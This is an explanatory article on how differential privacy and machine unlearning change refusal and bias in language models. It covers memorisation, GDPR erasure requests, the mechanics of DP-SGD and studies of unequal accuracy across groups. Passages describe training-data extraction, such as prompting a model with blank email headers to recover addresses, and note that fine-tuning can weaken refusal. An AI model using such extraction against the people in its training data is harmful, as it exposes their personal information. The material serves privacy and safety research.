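# How differential privacy and machine unlearning affect refusal and bias in language models

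## Privacy techniques, refusal and bias: the basic ideas

Differential privacy and machine unlearning are techniques for protecting people whose data was used to train a machine-learning model. Differential privacy limits how much the model can learn from any one record during training. Machine unlearning tries to undo the effect of data that someone wants removed after the model has been trained. Engineers apply both to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one).

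Language models also learn behaviour unrelated to privacy, such as declining some dangerous requests and treating demographic groups more or less evenly. This behaviour depends on the model's weights, the same numbers that a privacy technique changes. So a measure that protects someone's phone number could, in principle, also change how a chatbot answers a question about explosives.

### What a language model remembers

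A language model mostly learns general patterns, but it also stores some passages word for word. Researchers test for this by giving the model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the rest. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) applied this test to 483 manually confirmed email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models. Given up to 80 tokens of the preceding text, the largest model tested (6.9 billion parameters) reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, including almost 20% of the email addresses. The smallest reproduced 2.7%.

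An attacker can sometimes extract training data without knowing the text that precedes it. For *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with an email header whose fields were blank. The replies contained 374 distinct addresses, averaged over three runs, from the Enron emails, a corporate archive in the model's training data. Commercial models also leak training data. The experiments in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered roughly 77% of the first Harry Potter book near-verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3, without any trick to bypass the safeguards.

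Raw counts like these can overstate memorisation, because a good predictor sometimes completes a text correctly without having seen it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran the same test on Wikipedia passages that the model OLMo 2 32B had trained on and on comparable passages it had not. When the missing piece was ten tokens long, the model correctly completed 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of the others, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, are more sceptical. Across 32 languages, their models recovered email addresses almost only when the prompt already contained most of the answer, for instance in the owner's name. When the researchers excluded such prompts, recovery fell close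 to zero. But their largest model had recovered only about 1% of the addresses before the exclusion, so the result may not apply to models that memorise more, and a blank email header contains no such clues. Models do memorise some personal data, but researchers disagree about how often.

### Requests for erasure

Under Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, a person can require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, the grounds include that the organisation no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis exists, or that the processing was unlawful.

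Deleting a row from a database may not be enough if a language model was trained on it, because the model may have memorised the row, as Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They add that the law treats deletion as a yes-or-no matter, while technical removal comes in degrees. At present, people often get a filter on the output instead. A reputation-management practitioner, in the Society for Computers & Law's *When a Client Asks You to Correct What AI Says About Them*, describes OpenAI's removal route as suppression and warns that with most providers' tools a new prompt can still bring back a similar claim.

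Regulators have pressed developers to respect people's data rights without settling how they should comply. Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance* reports that Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that OpenAI had not given people accessible ways to see, correct and delete their information. France's data protection authority accepts in CNIL's *AI and GDPR* that cost or technical impossibility may sometimes justify refusing a request. It also allows developers to answer many requests at once by retraining periodically, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. A developer can try to avoid the problem by making the model itself anonymous, but the European Data Protection Board sets a strict test. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*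 explains that it must be very unlikely that anyone could identify the people behind the data or extract their data from the model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that training would have produced almost the same model, with almost the same probability, whether or not any one record was in the data. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record, and a training procedure A that involves some randomness. Let S be any set of models that A might produce. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study of memorisation in neural networks, gives the condition as:

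Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget ε sets how strong the guarantee is, and a smaller ε means more privacy. δ is a tiny allowance for failure, often around one in a billion. The guarantee also holds when D and D′ are swapped, so the record can neither raise nor lower the probability of an outcome by much more than a factor of e^ε.

That factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. Suppose a model trained without your record would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of repeating your phone number, say by a lucky guess. With your record in the data, that chance could rise to as much as 2.7 in 10,000 at ε = 1, or nearly 30% at ε = 8. The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is therefore rather weak, though researchers often use that value.

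The DP guarantee is an upper limit on leakage, and measured leakage tends to be well below it. In the experiments for *The Secret Sharer*, the researchers planted a secret in a training text, trained seven private models at different values of ε, and found that the memorisation had disappeared. The best of these models had a test loss only 10% higher than one trained without DP. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) planted a sentence containing a secret code in the data for fine-tuning GPT-2 (training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset). After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the model could output the full code. DP cut the risk substantially, even with a fairly loose privacy budget. The sentence made up 0.25% of the data, or roughly 90 copies. The formal guarantee for 90 copies together is 90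 times weaker in ε than for one, so the measured protection was far stronger than the guarantee.

Repetition also matters in practice, because the guarantee covers whatever unit the developer picks as a "record". *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's one-billion-parameter model of the same name, which has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee is much weaker for someone whose address appears in a hundred sequences. A test on about a million training samples detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, while every earlier Gemma model trained without DP showed some. VaultGemma was less capable than a non-private Gemma of the same size, scoring 51.8% against 71.3% on easy science questions and 11.2% against 39.8% on trivia questions.

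VaultGemma is unusual in using DP from the first step of training. A common alternative that takes less compute is to apply DP only while fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model, which protects the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. The standard method for both is DP-SGD, which limits how much each example can affect a model update and then adds random noise.

### Machine unlearning

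Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. The chosen data form the forget set, and the data whose effect should stay form the retain set. Ideally, the result would match a new model trained from scratch on only the retain set. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call that new model the retrained model and judge it impractical for large language models because training it takes too much computation.

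Some methods keep most of the certainty of retraining but need less computation. The developer splits the training data into parts, saves copies of the model during training, and after a deletion request restarts from a copy that was not trained on the forget set. This works only if the developer planned for it before training. For an existing model, developers usually use approximate unlearning, which trains the model further to reduce the forget set's influence while preserving the model's behaviour on the retain set. For example, negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to disprefer its answers on the forget set, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles its internal activations on that data.

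Approximate unlearning comes with no guarantee, and nobody can compare the result with a model retrained without the forget set, because no such model has been trained. Qiu and colleagues therefore restate the goal as making the model stop memorising the forget set while preserving everything else. In practice, the procedure preserves the model's behaviour on a sample of everything else. If that sample contains no refused requests, nothing in the training protects refusal.

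### Refusal and its tests

In pretraining, by far the longest stage of training, a language model learns to continue text of every kind, including harmful text. Developers then train it to follow instructions. Late in the process, safety tuning teaches it to refuse harmful requests, typically by rewarding safe replies over unsafe ones. This refusal behavior can be fragile. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which further fine-tuning weakened refusal even though the new task was harmless. Timing may therefore matter for privacy techniques, since DP in pretraining comes before safety tuning, while deletion requests usually come after it.

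The standard test has two halves. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, a study with the same lead author, sent models harmful requests and had a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise refusals, mark each reply. The share that the classifier does not mark as refused is the misuse rate. They also sent harmless requests that sound harmful, of the type "How do I kill a Python process?", where a refusal is the mistake. Three models, before any protective technique, show why one half is not enough:

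| Model | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 37% |

The model that refuses harmful requests most often (first column) also refuses harmless ones most often (second column). A privacy technique that made a model refuse more of everything would therefore look like a safety improvement in a test that used only harmful requests.

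A reply can also be harmless without being a refusal. A model damaged by training might answer a request for bomb-making instructions with repeated words or vague remarks about chemistry. The classifier would count this as a non-refusal, which raises the misuse rate, even though the reply is useless for making a bomb. Meng, Chen and colleagues instead measure the harmful-response rate, which papers usually call attack success rate. A second model scores each reply for harm, and only replies above a threshold count. Each of their 404 test prompts had drawn a harmful answer from at least one of their six starting models, so their rates describe hard cases rather than everyday use.

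A model's misuse rate and the toxicity of its replies can move in opposite directions, so whether the model seems less safe can depend on the measure used. In one test by Meng, Cong and colleagues, an unlearning method raised a Llama-2 model's misuse rate from 2.4% to 10.2%, while the average toxicity of its replies to a separate set of prompts fell from 0.19 to 0.15.

### Two meanings of bias

The first meaning of bias is unequal accuracy, where a model makes more errors for one demographic group than for another. For example, a hospital's model for flagging urgent patient messages might miss 5% of those from native speakers and 15% of those from recent immigrants. This could happen because the model was trained on few messages written the way recent immigrants write, even if it has learned no prejudice against them.

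The second is stereotype preference, where a model favours stereotyped statements over their opposites. The StereoSet benchmark gives a model versions of a sentence that differ by a word or so, such as "The old man was forgetful" and "The old man was sharp", and records which it prefers. A score of 50 means it picks the stereotype half the time. Meng, Chen and colleagues turn this into a risk score by dividing its distance from 50 by 50, so a model at 60 and a model at 40 both score 0.2. Meng, Cong and colleagues also show the model stereotyped sentences and count how often it agrees.

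A model can have either problem without the other, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other. The stereotype tests have another weakness when used to study techniques that can damage a model, because the damage can make the model look fair. A model that chooses at random scores 50, which is perfect, and one that answers in gibberish never agrees with a stereotype. The same damage would make the model look dangerous on the misuse rate.

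### Reading a change in a score

Many papers report side effects as relative change, which is the change in a risk score divided by its starting value. This allows comparison between scores on different scales, but it misleads when the starting value is small. For example, a misuse rate that goes from 0.02 to 0.04 has risen by 100%, while one that goes from 0.40 to 0.44 has risen by only 10%. Yet the second model now lets through 40 more harmful requests per thousand, compared with 20 more for the first.

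Published percentage changes can mislead in the same way when the starting value is missing. In the raw scores of Meng, Cong and colleagues, one unlearned model's misuse rate rose 96%, from 0.024 to 0.047, which is 23 more unrefused requests per thousand. The rate for a model fine-tuned with DP at ε = 8 rose only 17%, from 0.728 to 0.851, but that is 123 more per thousand. To limit this problem, the researchers leave a comparison out of their totals when the starting score is at most 0.05 and the change is smaller than 0.05.

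Some change in these scores would not be surprising, since Barez and colleagues list interference between unlearning and other safety measures as an open problem. It is harder to establish whether a privacy technique caused a change in refusal or bias, and how. The technique might weaken refusal as any late fine-tuning does, make the whole model less capable, or disrupt something specific to the people or data it was meant to protect. Each of these would need a different remedy.

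## How clipping and noise affect small groups

DP-SGD clips each example's contribution to training and adds random noise. Both steps can reduce accuracy more for a small group than for a large one. Some proposed explanations imply that a better algorithm could remove this disparity, while others imply that part of it comes with the privacy guarantee itself.

### One step of DP-SGD

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, and it points in the direction that would increase the model's error on that example fastest. It is usually short for an example that the model already handles well and long for one that it gets badly wrong. Ordinary training averages the gradients and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD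 does the following instead:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example i in the batch.
2. Clip each gradient to length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length. A gradient shorter than C stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add noise: G = Σ ḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²). The noise is a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σC.
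4. Update the weights θ: θ ← θ − η × G / B, where B is the number of examples in the batch and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Without clipping, a single unusual example could shift the sum of the gradients by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. Clipping limits that shift to at most C, the clipping threshold, so noise in proportion to C can hide it.

Every training step also uses some of the privacy budget. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough rule that ε grows with B√T / (σN), where T is the number of steps and N the number of training examples. A developer with a fixed budget therefore cannot keep training until the model catches up on a group it learns slowly, unless they add more noise.

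### A worked example

Suppose a batch contains 90 examples from a majority group and 10 from a minority group. The majority's gradients all have length 0.5 and point the same way. The minority's gradients all have length 4 and point in a perpendicular direction, because the model would need to learn something different to handle those examples. Without clipping, the gradients sum to 90 × 0.5 = 45 in the majority's direction and 10 × 4 = 40 in the minority's.

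When C = 1, the majority's gradients are too short to be clipped, but the minority's shrink from length 4 to 1, so the sum becomes (45, 10). With σ = 5, the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 5, so the majority's signal is 9 times the noise and the minority's is only twice the noise.

Raising C seems an obvious fix, but it also raises the noise:

| Clipping limit C | Summed update | Noise (σC) | Majority signal-to-noise | Minority signal-to-noise |
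|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (45, 5) | 2.5 | 18 | 2 |
| 1 | (45, 10) | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | (45, 40) | 20 | 2.25 | 2 |

The minority's ratio stays at 2 throughout. Each of its ten members can add at most C to the sum, and the noise is 5C, so the ratio cannot exceed 10/5 at any clipping limit. In general, a group's ratio in one update is at most the number of its members in the batch divided by σ. The noise that DP adds to hide one person's contribution also hides much of what ten people have in common.

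A signal-to-noise ratio of 2 in one step can improve over many steps, because the noise is different at each step and largely cancels out, while the signal adds up. If the gradients stayed the same for 100 steps, the signal would grow a hundredfold and the noise only tenfold, giving a ratio of 20. The effect of clipping does not cancel out, because at C = 1 each of the 100 updates would shrink the minority's part by the same three-quarters.

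Real groups have a lot in common, so their gradients are rarely perpendicular, and what a model learns from the majority usually helps the minority too. But their gradients do differ in length. Common examples dominate the early updates, so the model soon handles them well and their gradients shrink. Rare examples keep long gradients for longer, so clipping slows the model's progress on them.

### Faces, tweets and a rare digit

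Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the effect in classifiers. They trained one model to recognise gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned faces. DP reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. They trained another model to estimate age and tested it on 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. With DP, the model tended to be less accurate on the smaller combinations, and accuracy fell most on the classes where the model trained without DP was already least accurate.

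They also trained a model to label tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African American English. The DP models, at ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, learned the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly but were much less accurate than the ordinary model on the African American English ones. Because the DP model had failed to match the ordinary one after two days of training, the researchers had made the task easier by adding an emoji that indicated both sentiment and dialect to about 90% of the tweets. A model could therefore get most tweets right by learning a few emoji, so the result is good evidence that DP slows the learning of rare signals but weaker evidence about how well a model understands a dialect.

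In a test on photographs of plants and animals, the DP model did much worse on most of the small classes but did well on reptiles, which were also fairly rare, so class size was not the only factor.

To separate the effects of clipping and noise, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the 8s. Clipping alone lowered this to 93%, as did noise alone. Using both lowered it to 77%, a drop of 20 points, which is much more than the two separate four-point drops added together. Accuracy on the plentiful 2s fell only from 99% to 98% when both were used.

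The lengths of the gradients suggest why the network failed to learn the 8s when clipping and noise were combined. With noise alone, the 8s had gradients long enough to stand out from the noise. With clipping alone, their updates were small but steady, and they still reached parts of the network that the other digits did not use. With both, the clipped gradients of the 8s were about as small as the noise. The network never learned the 8s properly, so their gradients stayed long (about 110 after 60 passes through the data, against 11 for the common digits) and clipping kept shortening them. The ceiling from the worked example is consistent with this. A batch of 256 contained two or three 8s and σ was 0.8, so the 8s' signal could be at most about 3 times the noise, compared with about 35 times for a common digit.

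Larger batches narrowed the gap but used more of the privacy budget. Longer training did not narrow it.

### Separating the harm from clipping and from noise

Later researchers agreed that the gap was real but disagreed about its cause. Berrada and colleagues list four studies of image classifiers, with accuracy gaps from about 2.5% to about 20%. These studies variously attributed the gaps to clipping together with noise, larger gradients in minority groups, unbalanced classes, and difficult examples.

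Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, put the question mathematically. They define a group's excessive risk as its expected loss (a score for the model's error) under private training minus its loss under the best non-private model. They then approximate what one DP-SGD step adds to a group's loss compared with an ordinary step. The extra loss splits into a part due to clipping and a part due to noise. Leaving out a smaller correction to the clipping part, these are:

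- clipping: η × ⟨gₐ, g − ḡ⟩
- noise: ½ × η² × σ²C² × Tr(Hₐ)

In the clipping term, gₐ is the average gradient of group a, and g and ḡ are the average gradients of the whole dataset before and after clipping. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way, so the term is large when clipping has removed a part of the average gradient that would have reduced the group's loss.

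In the worked example, clipping changes the average gradient from g = (0.45, 0.40) to ḡ = (0.45, 0.10), a loss of (0, 0.30). The minority's average gradient is (0, 4), so its clipping term is 1.2η, while the majority's average gradient is (0.5, 0), so its clipping term is zero. An ordinary step would have reduced the minority's loss by about 1.6η, but the clipped step reduces it by about 0.4η.

The noise term depends on Tr(Hₐ), which measures how sharply the group's loss curves upwards when the weights move at random. It tends to be high for examples near the decision boundary, where a small change in the weights can change the model's answer. For a classifier with two classes, one factor in Tr(Hₐ) is 0.5 when the model gives both classes equal probability and about 0.02 when it gives one class 99%, so noise does about 25 times as much damage in the first case, other things being equal. Unusually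 large input values increase the noise term, and they also increase the clipping term because they produce long gradients.

In experiments, Tran and colleagues found that a group's share of the data was not a main influence on the gap, and that gradient length and closeness to the decision boundary mattered more. This would explain the result for reptiles, since a small group whose members are easy to recognise has short gradients and lies far from the boundary, so it loses little. In practice, small groups still often lose a lot because the model has had little chance to learn them.

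The analysis's rule for when clipping hurts one group more than another assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. The researchers report that their conclusions also held in experiments that broke this assumption, though those experiments used small networks on tabular data. The rule is also very conservative. If a group's gradients are long enough to pass a certain threshold, clipping is guaranteed to hurt that group more. In the worked example, the minority scores 0.38 against a threshold of 3.65, so the rule doesn't identify it as the group hurt more, even though it is the only group that clipping harms.

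### The direction of the update

Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) criticise the rule for the same reason in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*. On a census dataset, the rule failed at every training step to detect a clear disparity. They attribute this to the rule using only gradient lengths, which discards information about direction, and they argue that changes in direction cause most of the harm.

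Clipping can shorten the summed update and change its direction. A developer can correct the length with a higher learning rate, but no learning rate can correct the direction. In the worked example, the update points about 42 degrees away from the majority's direction before clipping and only about 13 degrees away after it, so the model's training steps then suit the majority almost exclusively.

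Clipping can change both the length and the direction of an update. Esipova and colleagues tested these errors separately by training two networks on a version of MNIST with few 8s, without adding noise. One network's updates had only the error in length, and the other's had only the error in direction. The error in length left accuracy on the 8s at 93.5%, while the error in direction reduced it to 84.1%. Accuracy on the 2s fell much less, from 99.0% to 96.8%.

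This experiment shows which of clipping's two effects does more damage, but it included no noise, so it cannot show that clipping matters more than noise. The paper argues from theory that random errors from noise cancel out over many steps, while a consistent error in direction accumulates. That is reasonable, but in the experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, clipping alone caused a loss of only four points, and the large loss appeared when noise was added. The best evidence for the paper's explanation is that correcting the direction helped even with the noise still in place.

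### Changing how clipping works

If clipping is the problem, a developer can try giving each group its own clipping limit, as in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020). This method requires a group label for every training example. Collecting labels for race or sex creates a new privacy risk and may be illegal.

Another remedy, global scaling, needs no labels. The developer picks a number Z that should be at least as large as the longest gradient, then multiplies every gradient by C/Z. All of them shrink by the same factor, so the sum keeps its direction. In the worked example, with Z = 4 and C = 1, the sum becomes (11.25, 10) and the noise stays at 5. The majority's signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls from 9 to 2.25, and the minority's stays at 2.

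Global scaling already existed as a way to make DP training work better in general. The original version discards any gradient longer than Z, which is risky for groups with long gradients. Esipova and colleagues changed it to clip those gradients instead, and to adjust Z during training using a noisy count of how many gradients were too long. They compared the methods on MNIST, at ε of about 5.9, and on a task of recognising gender in photographs of celebrities, at ε of about 2.5. In the photographs, the disadvantaged group was people wearing glasses, who appeared in 12% of the male images and 2% of the female ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

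| Training method | Digit 2 | Digit 8 (rare) | Faces without glasses | Faces with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 98.0 | 84.3 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| Standard DP-SGD | 89.0 | 26.3 | 86.5 | 74.0 |
| Separate limit per group | 89.5 | 59.3 | 91.8 | 79.7 |
| Global scaling | 90.6 | 62.0 | 93.1 | 82.5 |
| Global scaling with adjustable Z | 92.0 | 65.5 | 94.2 | 84.5 |

Every remedy helped the disadvantaged group, and none hurt the majority. The majority avoided the loss that the worked example would suggest, presumably because the steps' better direction makes up for their extra noise over a long training run. But even with the best method, the 8s scored 18.8 points lower than in training without DP, while the 2s scored only 6 points lower. The networks were also small and trained from scratch, and standard DP-SGD did very badly on them, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

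Tran and colleagues left clipping unchanged and added penalties to the training objective that discourage differences between groups in the two harmful terms. On a bank's marketing data, well-chosen penalties narrowed the gap between the groups and reduced the loss for both. The method slows training and needs group labels.

### Rare cases that a model has to memorise

Changing how clipping is done may not close the gap completely. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some accuracy on rare cases depends on memorising individual examples, which DP is designed to prevent.

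Suppose a program that sorts animal photographs has 50,000 training images, and only one shows a kiwi. Remembering that label is worthwhile if about one in 50,000 of the photographs it will see later shows a kiwi, but useless if only one in a billion does. The program cannot tell which is true from a single photograph. In many real collections, rare cases together make up a large share of the data, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Ignoring all one-off examples would then cause many errors, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise all of them, including some that turn out to be useless. In one of Feldman's calculations, with 50,000 examples from a long-tailed collection of 50,000 kinds of case, about 17% of the examples are one-offs, and a program that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible program.

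Feldman defines memorisation of an example as the probability that the model labels it correctly when trained on it, minus the probability that it does so when trained without it. DP limits this difference. If the best guess without the example would be right with probability p, a private model trained on the example labels it correctly with probability at most e^ε × p + δ. With ten equally likely labels, p is 0.1, so the limit is about 27% at ε = 1 and 60% at ε = 1.8.

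Under the same formula, the limit for ten labels exceeds 100% when ε is above 2.3, so it no longer restricts anything. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a DP classifier with ten classes does badly on a small group at ε = 8. The limit can still be restrictive when there are many possible answers. At ε = 8, it is about 6% for a fact that a model would guess correctly one time in 50,000. It weakens quickly with repetition, because the formula uses 2ε for two examples of the same kind.

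Limiting memorisation reduces accuracy unequally when groups differ in how many one-off cases they contain. Feldman calculates the effect for two groups with the same variety of cases, one with 50,000 examples and the other with 10,000. Limiting memorisation to 0.5, which corresponds to ε of about 1.8, adds about 1.5 points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. A more varied group can also lose more accuracy. When both groups have 50,000 examples, a group with five times as many kinds of case loses about 3.1 points and the other loses about 1.5.

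*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of this theory on language tasks, and more recent work generally supports it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments on both images and text support the theory. It adds that it is unclear whether the theoretical results carry over to more typical datasets, and that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model that has memorised rare examples can also handle new combinations of rare features better. If so, preventing memorisation could harm a small group more than Feldman's figures suggest, because it would also affect cases that were never in the training data.

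The memorisation argument is compatible with the accounts based on clipping. It sets a minimum accuracy loss for any private method, and clipping explains why DP-SGD in particular may lose more than that minimum. At the loose privacy budgets that developers often use, the minimum can be zero, so the choice of method matters more.

### An impossibility result with narrow conditions

Cummings, Gupta and colleagues proved in 2019 that no classifier of more than trivial accuracy can satisfy both exact differential privacy and exact equal opportunity, according to Berrada and colleagues' summary of the result. Equal opportunity means that people who deserve a positive decision, such as applicants who would repay a loan, are equally likely to get one whatever their group.

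Under exact differential privacy (δ = 0), changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so it can't make a possible outcome impossible. Any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time. So if training could produce a classifier from one dataset, it could produce the same classifier from every other, including datasets on which that classifier treats the groups unequally. Only classifiers that ignore their input, such as one that approves everyone, are exactly fair on every dataset.

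The proof requires both exact privacy (δ = 0) and exact fairness. It therefore doesn't cover DP-SGD, which uses Gaussian noise and has a δ above zero, or cases where a developer would accept a difference of one percentage point between groups. According to *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (Islam, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the same 2019 paper includes a private algorithm that is approximately fair. The theorem rules out a perfect solution, but it gives no reason to expect a large gap between groups in practice.

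### Private classifiers that start from a pretrained model

In many experiments that found large gaps, DP had also made the model much worse overall. Berrada and colleagues tested whether the gap remains when a private model is almost as accurate as an ordinary one. They pretrained an image classifier on 14 million public images, then fine-tuned it with DP to detect medical conditions in chest X-rays. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. On one of their two X-ray collections, the private model scored 79.5% at ε = 8, and an ordinary one scored 81.1%.

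They then compared the AUC for each group of patients with the AUC for all patients. They grouped patients by age, sex, race, insurance type and some combinations of these. Over 20 training runs, the private and ordinary models had similar gaps. The comparison was noisier for small groups, but the average difference was close to zero whatever the group's size. They conclude that the large gaps in earlier work are not inherent to private training.

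However, in the same study, the largest gap between any group and the whole population grew as privacy got stronger, from ε = 8 to ε = 0.5. Without DP, the largest gap was smaller still for race and sex, but larger for age and insurance type. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients. Once a hospital chooses a cut-off score, a model with equal AUC for two groups can still miss more sick patients in one of them. The researchers warn that private and ordinary models may treat a group alike only if it is large enough.

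They also found that measuring these gaps from a single training run can be misleading. They trained 50 private models at each privacy level on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random starting point. Accuracy on individual classes varied so much from run to run that it was unclear which class was worst. Some disparities reported in the literature may therefore be due to chance variation in a single run. Such variation cannot explain the largest ones, such as the fall from 84.3% to 26.3% on the rare 8s, which is an average over five runs and far larger than the variation between them.

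Pretraining cannot fully explain the better results, because the face classifier of Bagdasaryan and colleagues also started from a pretrained model. But it had far less private data and much smaller batches. Each batch of 256 contained about four darker-skinned faces. Berrada and colleagues used batches of 4,096, in which a group making up 1% of the data would contribute about 41 images. A group's signal can be no larger than its number of examples in the batch divided by σ, so that difference alone could matter a great deal. The X-ray study changed the pretraining, the amount of data and the batch size together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

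Fine-tuning a language model with DP also starts from a pretrained model, but Islam and colleagues found that DP increased some measures of bias in the language model BERT. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) attribute such increases to gradients that converge unevenly across groups.

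## Bias in language models trained with differential privacy

Studies of bias in language models trained with DP have reached opposite conclusions. DP made a filter for toxic comments worse at judging comments about every demographic group tested, and it made one small text generator produce more toxic text about women. Another generator's bias hardly changed, and a model pretrained with DP favoured stereotypes less than similar models trained without it. The researchers applied DP at different stages of training and defined bias differently.

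### A filter for toxic comments

Islam and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used to classify text, to recognise toxic comments. They trained only the last layers, which hold 7.6 million of the model's 109 million weights. They used about 216,500 online comments from the Jigsaw dataset for training and about 27,000 from a University of California, Berkeley, dataset. Labels showed which comments mention men, women, or transgender, white, Black or Asian people, so the groups here are the people a comment is about, who may not be its authors. They trained a filter without DP and filters with DP at five privacy budgets from ε = 9 to ε = 0.5, and averaged each result over three runs.

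Stronger privacy made the filter worse overall. Its recall (the share of toxic comments it catches) fell from 80.9% without DP to 64.2% at ε = 0.5 on Jigsaw, and from 62.3% to 37.1% on the Berkeley comments.

To measure bias, the researchers used AUC, here the chance that the filter ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. They calculated it in three ways for each group:

- Both comments mention the group. A low value means that the filter cannot tell abuse of the group from harmless talk about it.
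- Only the harmless comment mentions the group. A low value means that the filter treats a mention of the group as a warning sign.
- Only the toxic comment mentions the group. A low value means that the filter tends to miss abuse of the group.

Six groups, three calculations and two collections give 36 scores. All 36 were lower at ε = 0.5 than without DP, most by 4 to 11 points.

Equalised odds, another common fairness measure, mostly improved. It compares the filter's recall and false alarm rate for a group with those for everyone else. Smaller differences give a higher score, up to 1. For Jigsaw comments mentioning Black people, the score rose from 0.777 without DP to 0.901 at ε = 0.5.

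Equalised odds improved because recall fell. Suppose a filter catches 85% of the toxic comments about one group and 65% of those about another, a gap of 20 points. If DP lowers these rates to 60% and 55%, the gap shrinks to 5 points and equalised odds improves, although both groups have less protection. A filter that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. But for Berkeley comments mentioning Black people, equalised odds was best without DP.

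The 36 falling scores do not show that DP harmed these groups more than others. On Jigsaw, the AUC for all comments fell by 7.4 points, while the 18 group scores fell by 6.5 points on average. On the Berkeley comments, the falls were 6.5 and 6.0 points. Most of what the researchers call an increase in bias is therefore a general loss of quality. Some gaps between groups did widen. In the first calculation on Jigsaw, the gap between comments about Black and Asian people grew from 7.7 to 14.2 points, but the gap between comments about men and transgender people shrank from 9.8 to 1.0.

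Group size does not explain which groups' scores fell most. Transgender people were the smallest group in the Jigsaw training data, with 445 comments, and their score in the first calculation fell by only 0.8 points. The score for men, who had about 6,600 comments, fell by 9.7 points. But the test data contained only 26 toxic comments mentioning transgender people, so their small drop could be due to chance.

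The training data may explain one of the larger losses. About 72% of the Jigsaw training comments that mentioned Black people were toxic, compared with 33% of all training comments. A filter can learn from this to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity, and it needs subtler evidence to recognise the harmless comments. DP tends to preserve common signals and obscure rare ones, which would leave the crude rule in place. Consistent with this, harmless comments mentioning Black people lost 9.8 points in the second calculation, the most of any group.

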